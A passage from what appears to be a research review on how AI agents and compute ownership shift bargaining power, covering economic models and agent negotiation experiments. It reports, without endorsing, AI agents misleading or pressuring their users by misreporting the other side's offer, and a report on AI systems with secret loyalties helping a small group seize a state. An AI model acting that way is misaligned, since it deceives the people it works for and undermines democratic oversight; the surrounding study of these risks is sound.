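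Krier also suggests charging people a regular tax on the price they claim, so that a homeowner who demands $10 million in order to block a development pays tax on $10 million. This makes bluffing expensive, but it also charges people who honestly value their homes that highly.

Easier bargaining also doesn't settle who has to pay. If residents have a right to clean air, the factory must buy their consent; otherwise, they must pay it to stop polluting. Krier accepts that who gets the right affects who ends up richer, and that a poor farmer who urgently needs cash may sell a right cheaply. He would leave the choice of who gets the right to existing law and democratic politics, with the state enforcing the resulting contracts. But nobody can enforce a contract against the state, so a government can break a promise not to abuse its power. Krier hopes that public prices and automated audits would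 make this harder.

On inequality, he expects legal work that costs $10,000 today to cost pennies, and he compares agents to phones, which are no better for a billionaire than for anyone else. He would also give everyone a guaranteed basic agent. The phone comparison is close to the Coca-Cola comparison that Ord thought inference scaling had made obsolete. On the website of the Cosmos Institute, which published the essay, one reader replied that a world of contracts for everything might still favour the rich because they would have better agents.

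### What economists expect from markets with AI agents

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *The Coasean Singularity?*, though they also expect agents to reduce transaction costs greatly, especially for people who rarely make a certain kind of deal. For example, someone who buys a home once a decade faces professionals who sell homes every day, and an agent that has learned from millions of sales could offset that difference in experience.

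Agents also change how people bargain. A person usually wants to finish a negotiation because it takes up time, but an agent can start months early and negotiate with as many sellers at once as its compute allows. An agent helps a tenant who has no time to haggle, but if both sides use agents, the side with more compute has an advantage.

Shahidi and colleagues argue that agents should cost far less than human brokers and lawyers because software is cheap to copy. But they say an agent's price could rise with the stakes of the deal if more compute makes it perform better. They expect the benefit of extra compute to diminish eventually, in which case suppliers might give agents away and earn money from advertising or premium versions.

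An agent offered for free may not act entirely in the user's interest. The chapter distinguishes agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. The platform's agent may work better on that platform because it has access to more data, but it can also steer the user towards deals that benefit the platform.

### How small groups could gain more

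Large groups have the most to gain from easier organising because they find it hardest now. But small groups can use the same tools, and often have more money to spend on them. Five landlords who already meet regularly, for example, have little need for software to find one another, so they can spend their budget on legal research, forecasts and agents that bargain with each tenant separately.

Forethought's proposed tools for "strategic awareness" fit this pattern. They include forecasts on demand, automated scenario planning that runs hundreds of simulations, and automated analysis of public information about what powerful people and organisations are doing. Forethought expects governments and companies to be the main users at first, partly because the tools may need large inference budgets. It warns that if forecasts keep improving as users spend more on inference, the rich could get richer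 by outmanoeuvring or manipulating everyone else.

Forethought's sketches of coordination tools describe faster negotiation, cheap arbitration, software that introduces people with shared interests, and ways to check that others are keeping a promise without seeing their private data. Forethought warns that companies could use these tools to fix prices, and that a small group could use them to plan a coup. It therefore considers general progress in coordination tools risky and favours choosing versions that are harder to misuse. It still expects some of them to do more good than harm, but calls this an open question. It also worries that businesses will adopt the expensive tools first, while coordination across whole societies falls behind.

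Olson's theory explains why cartels might find such tools especially useful. Firms that agree to keep prices high usually need every competitor to join, because one outsider can charge slightly less and take their customers. Each firm can therefore threaten to stay out unless it gets a larger share. Software that divides the gains and quickly detects cheating would address both problems. Tenants campaigning for a new law don't need everyone to join, because a tenant who stays out takes nothing away from those who do. Jurcys and Fenwick, in *Copyright and Agentic Governance*, also list collusion among the dangers of letting agents negotiate the use of copyrighted works.

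Cheap agents can also weaken a large group's main advantage, its numbers. Shahidi and colleagues describe how AI-written job applications can flood employers and make it harder to pick the right candidate. The same could happen to public consultations. A 2,000-token letter costs one cent at $5 per million tokens, so a company could send a planning office 100,000 different letters for $1,000. Officials could no longer take a pile of letters as a sign that many residents care, and they would give little weight to a thousand real letters from tenants.

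For online platforms, Shahidi and colleagues discuss posting fees and checks that each account belongs to a different person. In a consultation, a fee of one dollar per letter would cost the company $100,000, which it might still pay if enough money were at stake. Verifying that each letter comes from a different resident would help the tenants more, because the company could not increase the number of residents by spending more.

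### Better public reasoning as a check on power

Some political power depends on people misunderstanding their own interests. Hadshar (2026), in *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*, argues that tools for better reasoning and information would therefore make power harder to concentrate. If voters can see that a proposal would hurt them, a leader will struggle to win a referendum or a legislative majority for it. Courts and legislatures respond to public opinion, so they would also be more likely to resist it.

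In Hadshar's view, AI tools can sometimes protect people who don't use them. Automated research could help a few journalists expose a plan, and better advice could change the decisions of a handful of officials. In these cases, giving a small amount of compute to the right users could protect many people who have none.

Hadshar wrote the note in half an hour and deliberately gave only the favourable case. She acknowledges that a powerful enough government could act despite public opposition, or make a deal with powerful companies against the public interest. *AI for epistemics* argues that the same technology could make public reasoning better or worse, and that an early change in either direction may reinforce itself. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that very fast AI progress could erode people's ability to understand what is happening and act in their own interests.

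### Assumptions that decide between the two cases

The argument that cheaper coordination favours large groups assumes that the cost of organising is what stops them from acting. Suppose a human organiser costs $50 per member and an AI mediator costs ten cents. Using the mediator saves 1,000 tenants $49,900 but saves five landlords only about $250. If the tenants lacked only an organiser, their position improves far more than the landlords'. But it may hardly improve if each tenant was waiting for someone else to pay the lawyer.

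Once the tenants are organised, the result depends on how much the landlords gain by outspending them, which Hirshleifer's ratio form represents with an exponent r. If the landlords spend ten times as much, the tenants have a 44 per cent chance of winning when r is 0.1, but only 9 per cent when r is 1. Easier coordination therefore helps large groups most in disputes where extra compute adds little to the chance of winning.

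It also matters whether the other side has to respond to an organised group. Tenants can use an agreement to apply pressure if they can withhold rent together or if their verified votes count in a local election. If the law lets the landlord evict them one at a time, the landlord can ignore even a unanimous demand that a mediator helped them reach.

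## What theory says about the income and control that come from owning compute

Tenants and landlords who use AI tools usually run them on someone else's compute. The owners of that compute may earn a large income from both sides, and may also be able to decide whom to serve. Income and control don't always go together. A company may earn little from customers who could not manage without it, or a lot from customers who could easily switch to another supplier.

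### Why a few companies may supply most AI models

Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* that high training costs and low running costs give large developers economies of scale. They cite an estimate of $130 million for the compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra. If training a model costs that much and each answer then costs one cent to produce, a developer that sells a billion answers has to charge 14 cents each to break even. One that sells 100 billion has to charge only 1.13 cents. The same model can also edit text, plan a holiday and check computer code, so one developer can spread its training costs over many industries.

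Those costs have risen quickly. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier models grew about threefold a year for 15 years. Suppose customers pay developers a total of $10 billion a year above running costs, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $1 billion a year. The market can support ten developers. If the cost triples two years in a row, to $9 billion, the market can support only one unless revenue grows too.

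The leading developer may strengthen its position by training on its users' conversations. Korinek and Vipra don't think this is the main source of better quality, and they cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that such learning can favour firms that are behind if the benefit of extra data falls quickly enough. Users' reluctance to switch also protects the leader, but ChatGPT users gain little when others join, unlike users of a social network. A developer's own use of its AI models could matter more than feedback from users, because better models can help its staff build the next ones faster. If progress doesn't become much harder, that developer could keep pulling ahead.

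The evidence for this theory since 2023 has been mixed. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, described a strong tendency towards natural monopoly, in which one company can serve a market more cheaply than several. OpenAI's GPT-4 then had a clear lead. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had overtaken the original GPT-4, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Users comparing answers preferred the top-ranked model to the second-ranked one only about 55 per cent of the time. The later version describes fierce competition and treats concentration as a future risk.

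Fierce competition can still lead to concentration later. If rivals cut the price to the one cent it costs to produce an answer, none of them recovers the cost of training. Korinek and Vipra point to online platforms, many of which lost money for years before a shake-out left a few survivors with monopoly profits.

Inference scaling works against this tendency because it adds to the cost of each answer. If every answer in the example used ten times as much compute, the small developer would have to charge about 23 cents per answer and the large one about 10, so the small developer's costs would be 2.3 times the large one's instead of 12 times. But both would need far more compute, which would make them more dependent on its owners.

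Some of those owners also compete with their customers. When Korinek and Vipra were writing, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was developing competing models. They warned that Microsoft could use this position to "strangle" OpenAI. Common ownership can also help customers, because a company that makes both chips and models doesn't pay another supplier's profit margin.

### Whether compute keeps earning rent

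If developers compete away their profits but all need the same scarce chips, much of the income may go to whoever owns the chips. In *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, Song (2026) uses an economic model to work out when that income lasts.

People in this economy buy a good that AI produces, a good in fixed supply such as well-located land, and everything else. As AI becomes more productive, its output gets cheaper. Whether land rents then rise depends on how much more AI output people buy:

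land rent = (β/γ) · (M − qX)

Here M is the economy's total stock of general resources, q is the resource cost of one unit of AI output, and X is the number of units. The constants β and γ show how much people value land and everything else. Suppose M is 1,000, β and γ are equal, and people buy 100 units at a cost of 1 each, so land rent is 900. If the cost falls to 0.1 and they buy 500 units, they spend 50 on AI output and land rent rises to 950. If they buy 2,000 units instead, they spend 200 and land rent falls to 800.

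Song then considers the rent on compute itself. In one case, compute is a fixed stock K that producers combine with other resources, and people want a fixed amount of output X. The rent is

R = [η / (1 − η)] · [X / (A · K^η)]^(1/(1 − η))

Song sets η, the share of producers' revenue that goes to the owners of compute, at 0.35. When productivity, A, rises, producers can supply the same output with fewer other resources, so total spending on that output falls. The owners of compute still receive 35 per cent as rent, but of a much smaller total. Each tenfold rise in productivity divides their rent by about 35. In the simulation, rent falls from 64.28 to 0.00000378 while the number of chips stays the same.

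In the other case, the one that resembles compute scarcity, compute puts a hard limit on output, and people want more than the limit allows. They bid against one another for the limited output, so the price stays high even when production costs almost nothing. The rent then rises from 445.50 to 606.53 in an economy with 1,000 units of general resources.

Compute rent also affects who gets other scarce things. Once people have bought their AI output, person i's share of the land is

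u = (1 − δ)μ + δε

- u is the person's share of the land, which Song calls access. It does not measure access to AI.
- δ is the fraction of their remaining wealth that people spend on land.
- μ is the person's share of everyone's remaining purchasing power, including any compute rent.
- ε is the share of the land the person owned to begin with.

If δ is one half, someone with 10 per cent of the purchasing power and 2 per cent of the land uses 6 per cent of the land. Owning an extra tenth of the compute adds about three percentage points to a person's share when the compute rent is 606.53, but almost nothing when the rent is close to zero.

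Under the formula, spreading one asset more evenly can also increase inequality. Suppose one person has 70 per cent of the purchasing power and 30 per cent of the land, and another has the reverse. Each uses half the land. If a reform divides ownership of the land equally, the first person then uses 60 per cent of it and the second uses 40 per cent.

All of these rents come from simulations, so the contrast between them is informative, but the amounts are not forecasts. Song also leaves out market power by assuming that sellers compete. A dominant seller could keep prices above cost even if compute were plentiful. High rents, however, give companies a reason to build more data centres, so they last only while demand stays ahead of new capacity.

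### How sellers choose the amount of inference

A supplier that charges by the token earns more when its model uses more tokens. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a supplier may use more inference than is worthwhile, even when it has competitors. In the paper's example, a supplier can run its model in a low or a high mode and charges 25 per cent more than its costs. The user values each percentage point of accuracy at two cents.

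| | Low mode | High mode |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 90% |
| Value to the user | $1.40 | $1.80 |
| Cost of compute | $0.25 | $1.00 |
| Price | $0.31 | $1.25 |
| User's gain | $1.09 | $0.55 |
| Supplier's profit | $0.06 | $0.25 |
| Total gain | $1.15 | $0.80 |

The high mode adds 40 cents of value for 75 cents of compute. The supplier still chooses it because the mode quadruples its profit and its only rival offers the user a gain of at most 38 cents. If users always pick the best offer, the strongest supplier will use as much inference as it can while still beating any offer a rival could make, so weaker competition leads to more wasted compute.

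Artola Velasco and colleagues also simulated markets with real models and school mathematics questions. Sellers' choices reduced the total benefit to 16 per cent below the possible maximum with nine small models, but only 0.6 per cent below it with three small reasoning models. Every simulated user valued accuracy equally, so the results can't show whether small customers lose more than large ones. A company that tests several suppliers may notice useless tokens on its bill, but a tenant with one legal question probably won't.

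One proposal is an auction in which suppliers bid a quality and a price. The user pays the winner the value of its answers minus the gain the second-best supplier offered, so a supplier that spends an extra 75 cents on compute to add 40 cents of value loses money. In a market with nine models, the auction increased users' gain by 29 per cent but cut suppliers' profits by 28 per cent, so suppliers might not want to take part.

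Scarcity weakens the incentive to oversell. In the table, the supplier earns 25 cents per dollar of compute in both modes, so if its chips are already fully booked, it gains nothing by using more of them on one customer. Under a flat monthly fee, the supplier has an incentive to provide less compute, because every extra token costs it money and brings in no revenue.

### When ownership gives control

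Song's formula covers only the income from compute. Song acknowledges that owners may be able to exclude others or gain political influence even when the rent is zero, and that studying this would require a different kind of model.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explains why control of an input can matter more than its price. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 per cent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ per cent. A company that spends 1 per cent of its budget on AI tools would see its costs rise by only about 1 per cent if their price doubled. But if it has reorganised its work around those tools, losing them could stop the work. Akimitsu gives the example of gallium, which accounts for almost none of a chip's cost but is essential for making certain chips.

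An input like this is a chokepoint, because whoever controls it can stop everything that depends on it. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that a large state can turn smaller partners' dependence on its trade into political power. More recently, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described how states that host the centres of global networks can cut off adversaries and gather information from what passes through. A cloud company may have similar power if it can close customers' accounts and see how much compute they use. Akimitsu also cites Sastry and colleagues, who argue that compute is unusually easy to govern because others can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it, and because few companies make the chips.

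Owning compute gives someone power over its users only if four conditions hold together.

| Condition | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Few owners control the compute | A customer whom one supplier refuses can go to another |
| There is no good substitute | An open-weight model on the user's own computer, or a human lawyer, does nearly as well |
| The owners can exclude people | The law requires suppliers to serve everyone, or the user can buy through a reseller |
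| The tool changes outcomes | People without it do almost as well as people with it |

Counting companies can overstate the number of independent owners. Akimitsu puts the concentration of frontier model developers at about 490 by company but above 5,000 by country, on the standard index where 10,000 means one owner has everything. A government can order every company in its territory to comply, so fifty competing suppliers may act as one when it restricts exports.

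The last condition depends on the kind of contest. In the Tullock contest described earlier, a supplier that cuts a customer's compute to a tenth of an opponent's does the customer little harm if the exponent r is 0.1, but a great deal if r is 1.

In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) lists related conditions under which the danger to human rights is greatest: the service is important to economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and users can't get an effective review. A company's terms of service may then work like private government. The last two conditions concern accountability. A supplier that has to give reasons and face appeals still has power but can't use it as freely. Marciniak stresses that concentration alone doesn't violate anyone's rights. Korinek and Vipra suggest borrowing rules from public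 utilities, which in the United States can't discriminate unreasonably between similar customers. Such a rule would make it harder for suppliers to exclude customers, without changing who owns the compute.

One objection to the chokepoint argument is that a concentrated market may only mean that one company is better than its rivals, as the economist Carl Shapiro has pointed out. Another is that companies that deal directly with users face more competition than those further up the supply chain. Akimitsu puts cloud computing at 1,410 on the same index and the machines that print the most advanced chips at 10,000, because only the Dutch company ASML makes those machines. A cloud provider may therefore have little power over its tenants, even though it depends heavily on its own suppliers.

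Others can also break a chokepoint, and they have a reason to try when its holder uses it. China holds about 1 per cent of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79 per cent of its cobalt, which suggests that its position depends on refineries rather than deposits. Other countries could build refineries, but this takes years. A substitute that arrives in five years doesn't help someone who needs an AI tool for a court case next month.

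### Exclusive access to the strongest AI

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's Forethought report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers a more extreme use of control, which is seizing a state. People who attempt this have always needed many helpers, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI that could do these helpers' work would remove that check. According to the LessWrong post *the coup that arrived early*, the report identifies three new dangers: AI workforces loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to advanced AI by a few people.

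Exclusive access to the strongest AI models is the danger most closely tied to compute. A developer can use its best model before anyone else. A small group with enough compute to run thousands of copies of a superior AI strategist or hacker could plan and act faster than its opponents, who might not know the system existed. The same applies between countries. In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies, Davidson warns that the United States may eventually have near-unilateral control of frontier AI, and that other countries' security could depend on access to it.

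This argument requires a much larger lead over rivals than refusing a customer does. If several rivals have systems of similar strength, none has exclusive access, and each can use its own system to detect or resist an attempt by another. The close competition that Korinek and Vipra found in 2024 is therefore evidence against the danger, at least for released models. It is weaker evidence about models that developers keep for internal use. The lead could also grow if AI greatly speeds up the development of its successors.

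Opponents also have resources other than AI. Data centres are large, fixed and dependent on electricity, so a government can find them and shut them down. A company acting alone would have to prevent that, while a head of government with access to the same systems might already control the police and the army. The argument is stronger for a group inside the state, or one with its support, than for a company that only owns a lot of compute.

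By contrast, *the coup that arrived early* argues that events have already made parts of the report's framing outdated, and that the institutions meant to prevent these dangers may be reproducing them by accident.

Giving more people access to the strongest systems would make it harder for one group to monopolise them, but it could create other dangers. Vipra and Korinek warned in 2023 that open models can help malicious users, and that competition may push developers to release products quickly and spend less on safety. A single dominant developer would face less of that pressure, but it would also be best placed to keep its strongest system to itself.

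## Experiments that match stronger AI agents against weaker ones

How much a better AI agent helps its user depends partly on the agent it faces. Researchers have begun to measure this by having agents of different strengths bargain with one another. Most of these experiments are simulations, but in one the agents traded people's real belongings.

### A market among Anthropic's employees

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which 69 of the AI company's employees let agents buy and sell belongings for them. Claude, the company's AI model, first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. For a week, the agents posted listings and haggled in the company's Slack workspace without consulting the employees. They closed 186 deals worth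 just over $4,000 in total, for goods ranging from a snowboard to a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one market, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges. Participants learned which one it was, and how the markets differed, only after they had answered a survey. Random assignment in the mixed markets makes it possible to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the person.

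| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price received as a seller, same item | $2.68 more | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer, same item | $2.45 less | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

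The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the first three results are statistically significant and the last two are not.

The median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05, so each price effect was about 12 or 13 per cent of the mean. Together, the effects imply that an Opus seller facing a Haiku buyer got about $5 more for an item than a Haiku seller facing an Opus buyer. In one case, a Haiku agent sold a broken bicycle for $38, and an Opus agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65.

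These estimates cover only the deals that agents chose to make, and Anthropic notes that they may overstate the effect if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities. The raw averages are even less reliable because they compare different goods. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a gap of $5.55, which is more than twice the estimate for the same item.

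Some of the extra deals may also have come at the expense of Haiku users, since an item that one agent buys is no longer available to another. Anthropic ran no market in which everyone had Haiku, so the experiment measures relative advantage and can't show whether Haiku users would have done better in such a market.

People with the weaker agent hardly noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated the deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and those made by Haiku 4.06. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce (p = 0.345). A sample of 28 may be too small to detect a moderate preference, but if users really can't tell the difference, they have little reason to complain or to pay for a better agent.

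The stakes were small, and the participants were all volunteers from the company that makes the models, trading with colleagues and spending their employer's money. One participant asked for an agent that would come across as nice and not as a haggler. A 13 per cent gap on a $12 item may not carry over to a salary or a legal settlement, where both sides have more reason to bargain hard and may check their agent's work.

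### Larger sums in simulated sales

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models in simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and real estate. Each model bargained with every other model and with itself, as both buyer and seller. The 50 products had real retail prices, and the seller's agent received an estimate of the wholesale cost. The buyer had one of five budgets, ranging from 20 per cent below the wholesale cost to 20 per cent above the retail price.

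To estimate what a weak agent costs its user, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen2.5 models as the weak ones. They compared prices in the 39 cases where every pairing had reached a deal. Compared with deals in which both sides had the strong agent, the price was 1.1 to 2.1 per cent higher when only the buyer had a weak agent, and 6.9 to 14.1 per cent lower (about 9.5 per cent on average) when only the seller did.

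The paper describes that last figure as lost earnings, but it is a fall in price, so the percentage loss of profit is larger. If a seller pays $80 for a product that would have sold for $100, a 9.5 per cent lower price cuts the profit from $20 to $10.50. The average price was about $1.4 million, so the most expensive products largely determine these percentages.

The seller's model also mattered more than the buyer's across the wider set of negotiations. Changing the seller's model moved the discount by up to 14.9 percentage points against a GPT-3.5 buyer, whereas the best and worst buyers' average discounts differed by only 2.6 points against a GPT-3.5 seller. The set-up probably explains part of this difference. Two strong agents settled at an average discount of only 6 per cent, so a weak buyer that never paid more than the retail price could do only about 6 points worse, while a weak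 seller could give up the whole margin.

If the asymmetry holds in real markets, a shopper would gain little from a better agent, but a small shop whose customers use strong agents could lose a lot.

A larger budget could even hurt buyers, because their agents bargained less and got smaller discounts. The average discount varied by almost 9 percentage points across budgets. Some weaker agents told the seller their budget and then paid more than the retail price.

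### A weak buyer that earned more than a strong one

A result in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) seems to contradict all this. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between a manufacturer and a retailer. The manufacturer makes a product for $30 a unit, and the retailer usually sells it for $60. Only the retailer knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40. The two have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment.

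In a version with a retail price of $120, the small, older model GPT-4o-mini earned $3,349 per deal as the buyer, excluding deals in which either side lost money. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.2 earned $2,059. After adjusting for failed and loss-making deals, GPT-4o-mini averaged $2,782. The paper concludes that a more capable model doesn't necessarily get a buyer the most value.

But each model seems to have bargained with a copy of itself. The 720 negotiations at this price are exactly enough for three models to play themselves in every condition, and the $60 results used for comparison come from such games. If so, GPT-4o-mini made its profit from a GPT-4o-mini seller while GPT-5.2 faced GPT-5.2, and the result doesn't show what would happen to a retailer that switched to the weaker model while its supplier kept the same agent. At $60, the two models also earned nearly equal shares of the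 joint profit as buyers (39.8 and 37.9 per cent), and 36 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's agreements lost money for one side.

Liang and Xu did run a direct test with GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini, at the $60 price.

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Buyer's profit | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | $655 | $777 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | $824 | $680 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | $562 | $931 |
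| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | $607 | $926 |

Each party earns more with GPT-5.2, whichever model the other side has. By upgrading, the buyer gains $45 against a strong seller and $169 against a weak one. The seller gains $246 against a strong buyer and $154 against a weak one. As in the simulated sales, the seller's model makes a larger difference than the buyer's when the opponent is strong.

But if both sides upgrade, the buyer ends up with $48 less than when both had the cheaper model. That drop may be due to chance, but the buyer is clearly no better off, and would lose another $45 by going back to GPT-5-mini. A supplier of AI models could sell the upgrade to both sides even though only the seller benefits from it.

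General capability also does not fully predict bargaining strength, so someone who pays for a top-ranked model may still get a poor negotiator. When the flagship models of three developers faced one another, Google's Gemini-3-Pro took 67 per cent of the joint profit as a buyer, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept 27 per cent as a seller. Qwen3-Max made soft counteroffers, which suggests a difference in disposition, a quality that Sharp and colleagues list separately from ability.

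### Dividing a sum and making it larger

In the simulated sales, the two sides negotiated only price, so once they had a deal, one side's gain was the other's loss. The manufacturer and retailer can also increase their joint profit by choosing the right quantity. The flagship models reached 98.9 per cent of the maximum joint profit, the middle tier 96.4 per cent and the older baseline models 91.0 per cent. Replacing baseline models with flagships on both sides would thus raise joint profit by about 9 per cent.

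Individual users have more at stake in the division. In the table above, a buyer's profit is 47 per cent higher in the best pairing than in the worst, at $824 compared with $562.

Better models also make fewer mistakes. A party accepted a contract that lost it money in 19.2 per cent of the baseline models' agreements, 0.6 per cent of the middle tier's and none of the flagships'. Nearly all of these contracts came from two models that don't reason before answering. Zhu and colleagues found similar mistakes in their weak models, such as buying above the user's budget, so their estimates partly reflect mistakes that later mid-priced models rarely make. The gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini is harder to attribute to such mistakes, because every negotiation between them ended in a deal and GPT-5-mini made no loss-making agreements when it negotiated with itself.

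Patience affected the division more than the model did. Both agents were told how quickly each side's profit lost value with every round. Buyers got 71 per cent of the joint profit on average when the seller was much less patient, and 40 per cent when the buyer was much less patient. Together, the factors the experiment varied explained only 15 per cent of the variation in buyers' shares, and patience accounted for 90 per cent of that explained variation. A tenant who has to move out by Friday may therefore do badly even with an excellent agent, if the landlord knows the deadline.

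### More compute for the same model

A stronger model and a larger compute budget are different advantages. The comparisons so far don't separate the two, because each changed the model. To measure what compute adds, an experiment has to use the same model with different amounts of compute.

Liang and Xu set GPT-5.2 to low, medium and high reasoning effort. More effort shortened the average negotiation from 2.95 rounds to 2.53 but had no statistically significant effect on what each side got. Both sides apparently had the same setting, though, so the test can't show what happens when only one side can use more effort.

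In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Google researchers Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one agent use extra compute while its opponent bargained normally. Before each turn, the agent drafts several messages based on different strategies. It then simulates the rest of the negotiation for each draft, with a second model playing the opponent. This second model is given the earlier negotiations between the two sides. The agent sends the draft that led to the best simulated result.

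The table shows how the results changed with the number of drafts, for agents built on Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Token counts are multiples of what the same agent uses without simulation. The paper gives no unit for the gains.

| Drafts per turn | Gemini: tokens | Gemini: gain | Claude: tokens | Claude: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6× | 4.3 | 5× | 3.1 |
| 4 | 11× | 12.1 | 13× | 4.7 |
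| 6 | 22× | 12.9 | 18× | 3.7 |
| 8 | 26× | 11.6 | 24× | 5.3 |
| 10 | 29× | 12.7 | 26× | 6.5 |

Gemini got nearly all its benefit from the first elevenfold increase, and the next 2.5-fold increase added no measurable benefit. Claude gained less throughout, and its gains were about as large as their margins of error. If the gains are percentage points of the sum at stake, and the two sides would otherwise have split it equally, Gemini's results imply an exponent r of at most about 0.2 in the contest formula. That is far below the estimate for Go, and would mean that a large advantage in compute gives only a modest advantage in bargaining.

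How the agent used the compute mattered too. Switching on a model's ordinary reasoning mode sometimes brought no clear gain, and in one game it made an agent built on Qwen do worse. The simulation method also relies on past negotiations with the same opponent. A company that keeps records of thousands of negotiations could use it well, but a customer who bargains once has no history to learn from.

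In another of the games, extra compute helped both sides. Each agent starts with 25 units of a good that it values at 0.5 per unit and the other agent values at 2.5. If they swap all 25 units, each gives up goods it values at 12.5 and receives goods it values at 62.5. Liu and colleagues found that joint value was highest when both agents used simulation. When negotiators can discover trades that benefit both sides, giving one side more compute doesn't necessarily hurt the other.

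Some decisions need only a little compute, and any more is wasted. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open-weight models on bidding in an auction. The models were given a short list of possible bids and the chance of winning with each. The best bid has the highest expected profit. If an item is worth $100 to the bidder, a $60 bid with a 50 per cent chance of winning earns $20 on average, while an $80 bid with a 70 per cent chance earns $14.

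With no reasoning, the model Qwen3-8B chose bids that earned 76 per cent of the best possible profit, only slightly more than the 71 per cent from choosing at random. With 256 tokens of reasoning it earned 78 per cent, with 512 tokens 82 per cent, and with 768 tokens 91 per cent. When it could stop on its own within a limit of 4,096 tokens, it earned 98 per cent, as much as an exact calculator. The improvement came late because the model has to work out the value of every bid before it can compare them.

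For the models that could finish in this way, reasoning cost about half a cent to one cent per decision, and the best bid was worth at least $1.75. Even if compute cost ten times as much, every bidder could afford to finish the calculation. A strict limit on tokens would do more harm, since Qwen3-8B loses about 16 per cent of the possible profit when stopped at 512 tokens. For a decision like this, usage limits could hurt small users more than a steep rise in price would.

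The auction study scored bids against fixed chances of winning, so rivals could not respond. In a real auction, competitors would change their bids once everyone calculated correctly. The models' wrong answers leaned towards the highest bid listed, which tended to favour the seller. A platform that earns money from bids therefore has little reason to correct these mistakes.

### What users bring to their agents

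Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) kept the model fixed and varied the people who wrote its instructions. According to Liang and Xu's summary, the agents' results reflected the differences between their users and amplified them. Liang and Xu also describe a competition in which 286 people wrote instructions for agents in 182,812 negotiations, and the strategy in those instructions was a central influence on the outcome.

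*Project Deal* points the other way, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who told their agents to bargain aggressively were not significantly more likely to sell their goods and did not pay less as buyers. They did sell for about $6 more, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the remaining difference of about $1 was not significant. This is only weak evidence that users don't matter, because a seller who knows what an item is worth and asks for it also affects the result, and in this market that mattered more than telling the agent to be aggressive.

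Users' time and attention may also affect how well their agents negotiate. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations between agents that used the same model. In some conditions, one agent could consult a simulated user. That side earned 13.7 per cent more on average when the user took an active part, 7.0 per cent more when the user answered questions only at the start, and no more when the user kept replying with phrases such as "I'll leave it to you".

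The benefit was largest in games about dividing a single sum, at 36 per cent when the agents haggled over one price. The average effect was close to zero in two games where the agents could gain by trading goods they valued differently. Involving a user also carried a risk, because in 14.3 per cent of those games the agent misled or pressured the user, for example by misreporting the other side's offer.

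The simulated user was a capable AI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, which had exact information about its preferences and was always available to reply. A person who is busy or doesn't know what a fair price would be might help an agent much less.

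## Experiments that give the same AI help to people of unequal skill

A first-time tenant and an experienced property lawyer could get very different results from the same AI model. To find out who gains more, researchers give people of unequal skill the same tool and compare their results with those of similar people without it. In some trials the weakest users gained the most, but in at least one they did worse than they would have without AI.

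### Support workers at one company

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 people who answered customers' technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Most of them worked in the Philippines. An assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3 suggested replies that workers could use, edit or ignore. Its developer had trained it on past conversations and given extra weight to those of the best workers.

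| Group | Change in problems resolved per hour |
|---|---|
| All workers with the assistant | +0.30 (15%) |
| Least skilled fifth | +0.5 (36%) |
| Most skilled fifth | No significant change |
| Less than one month in the job | +0.7 |
| More than a year in the job | No significant change |

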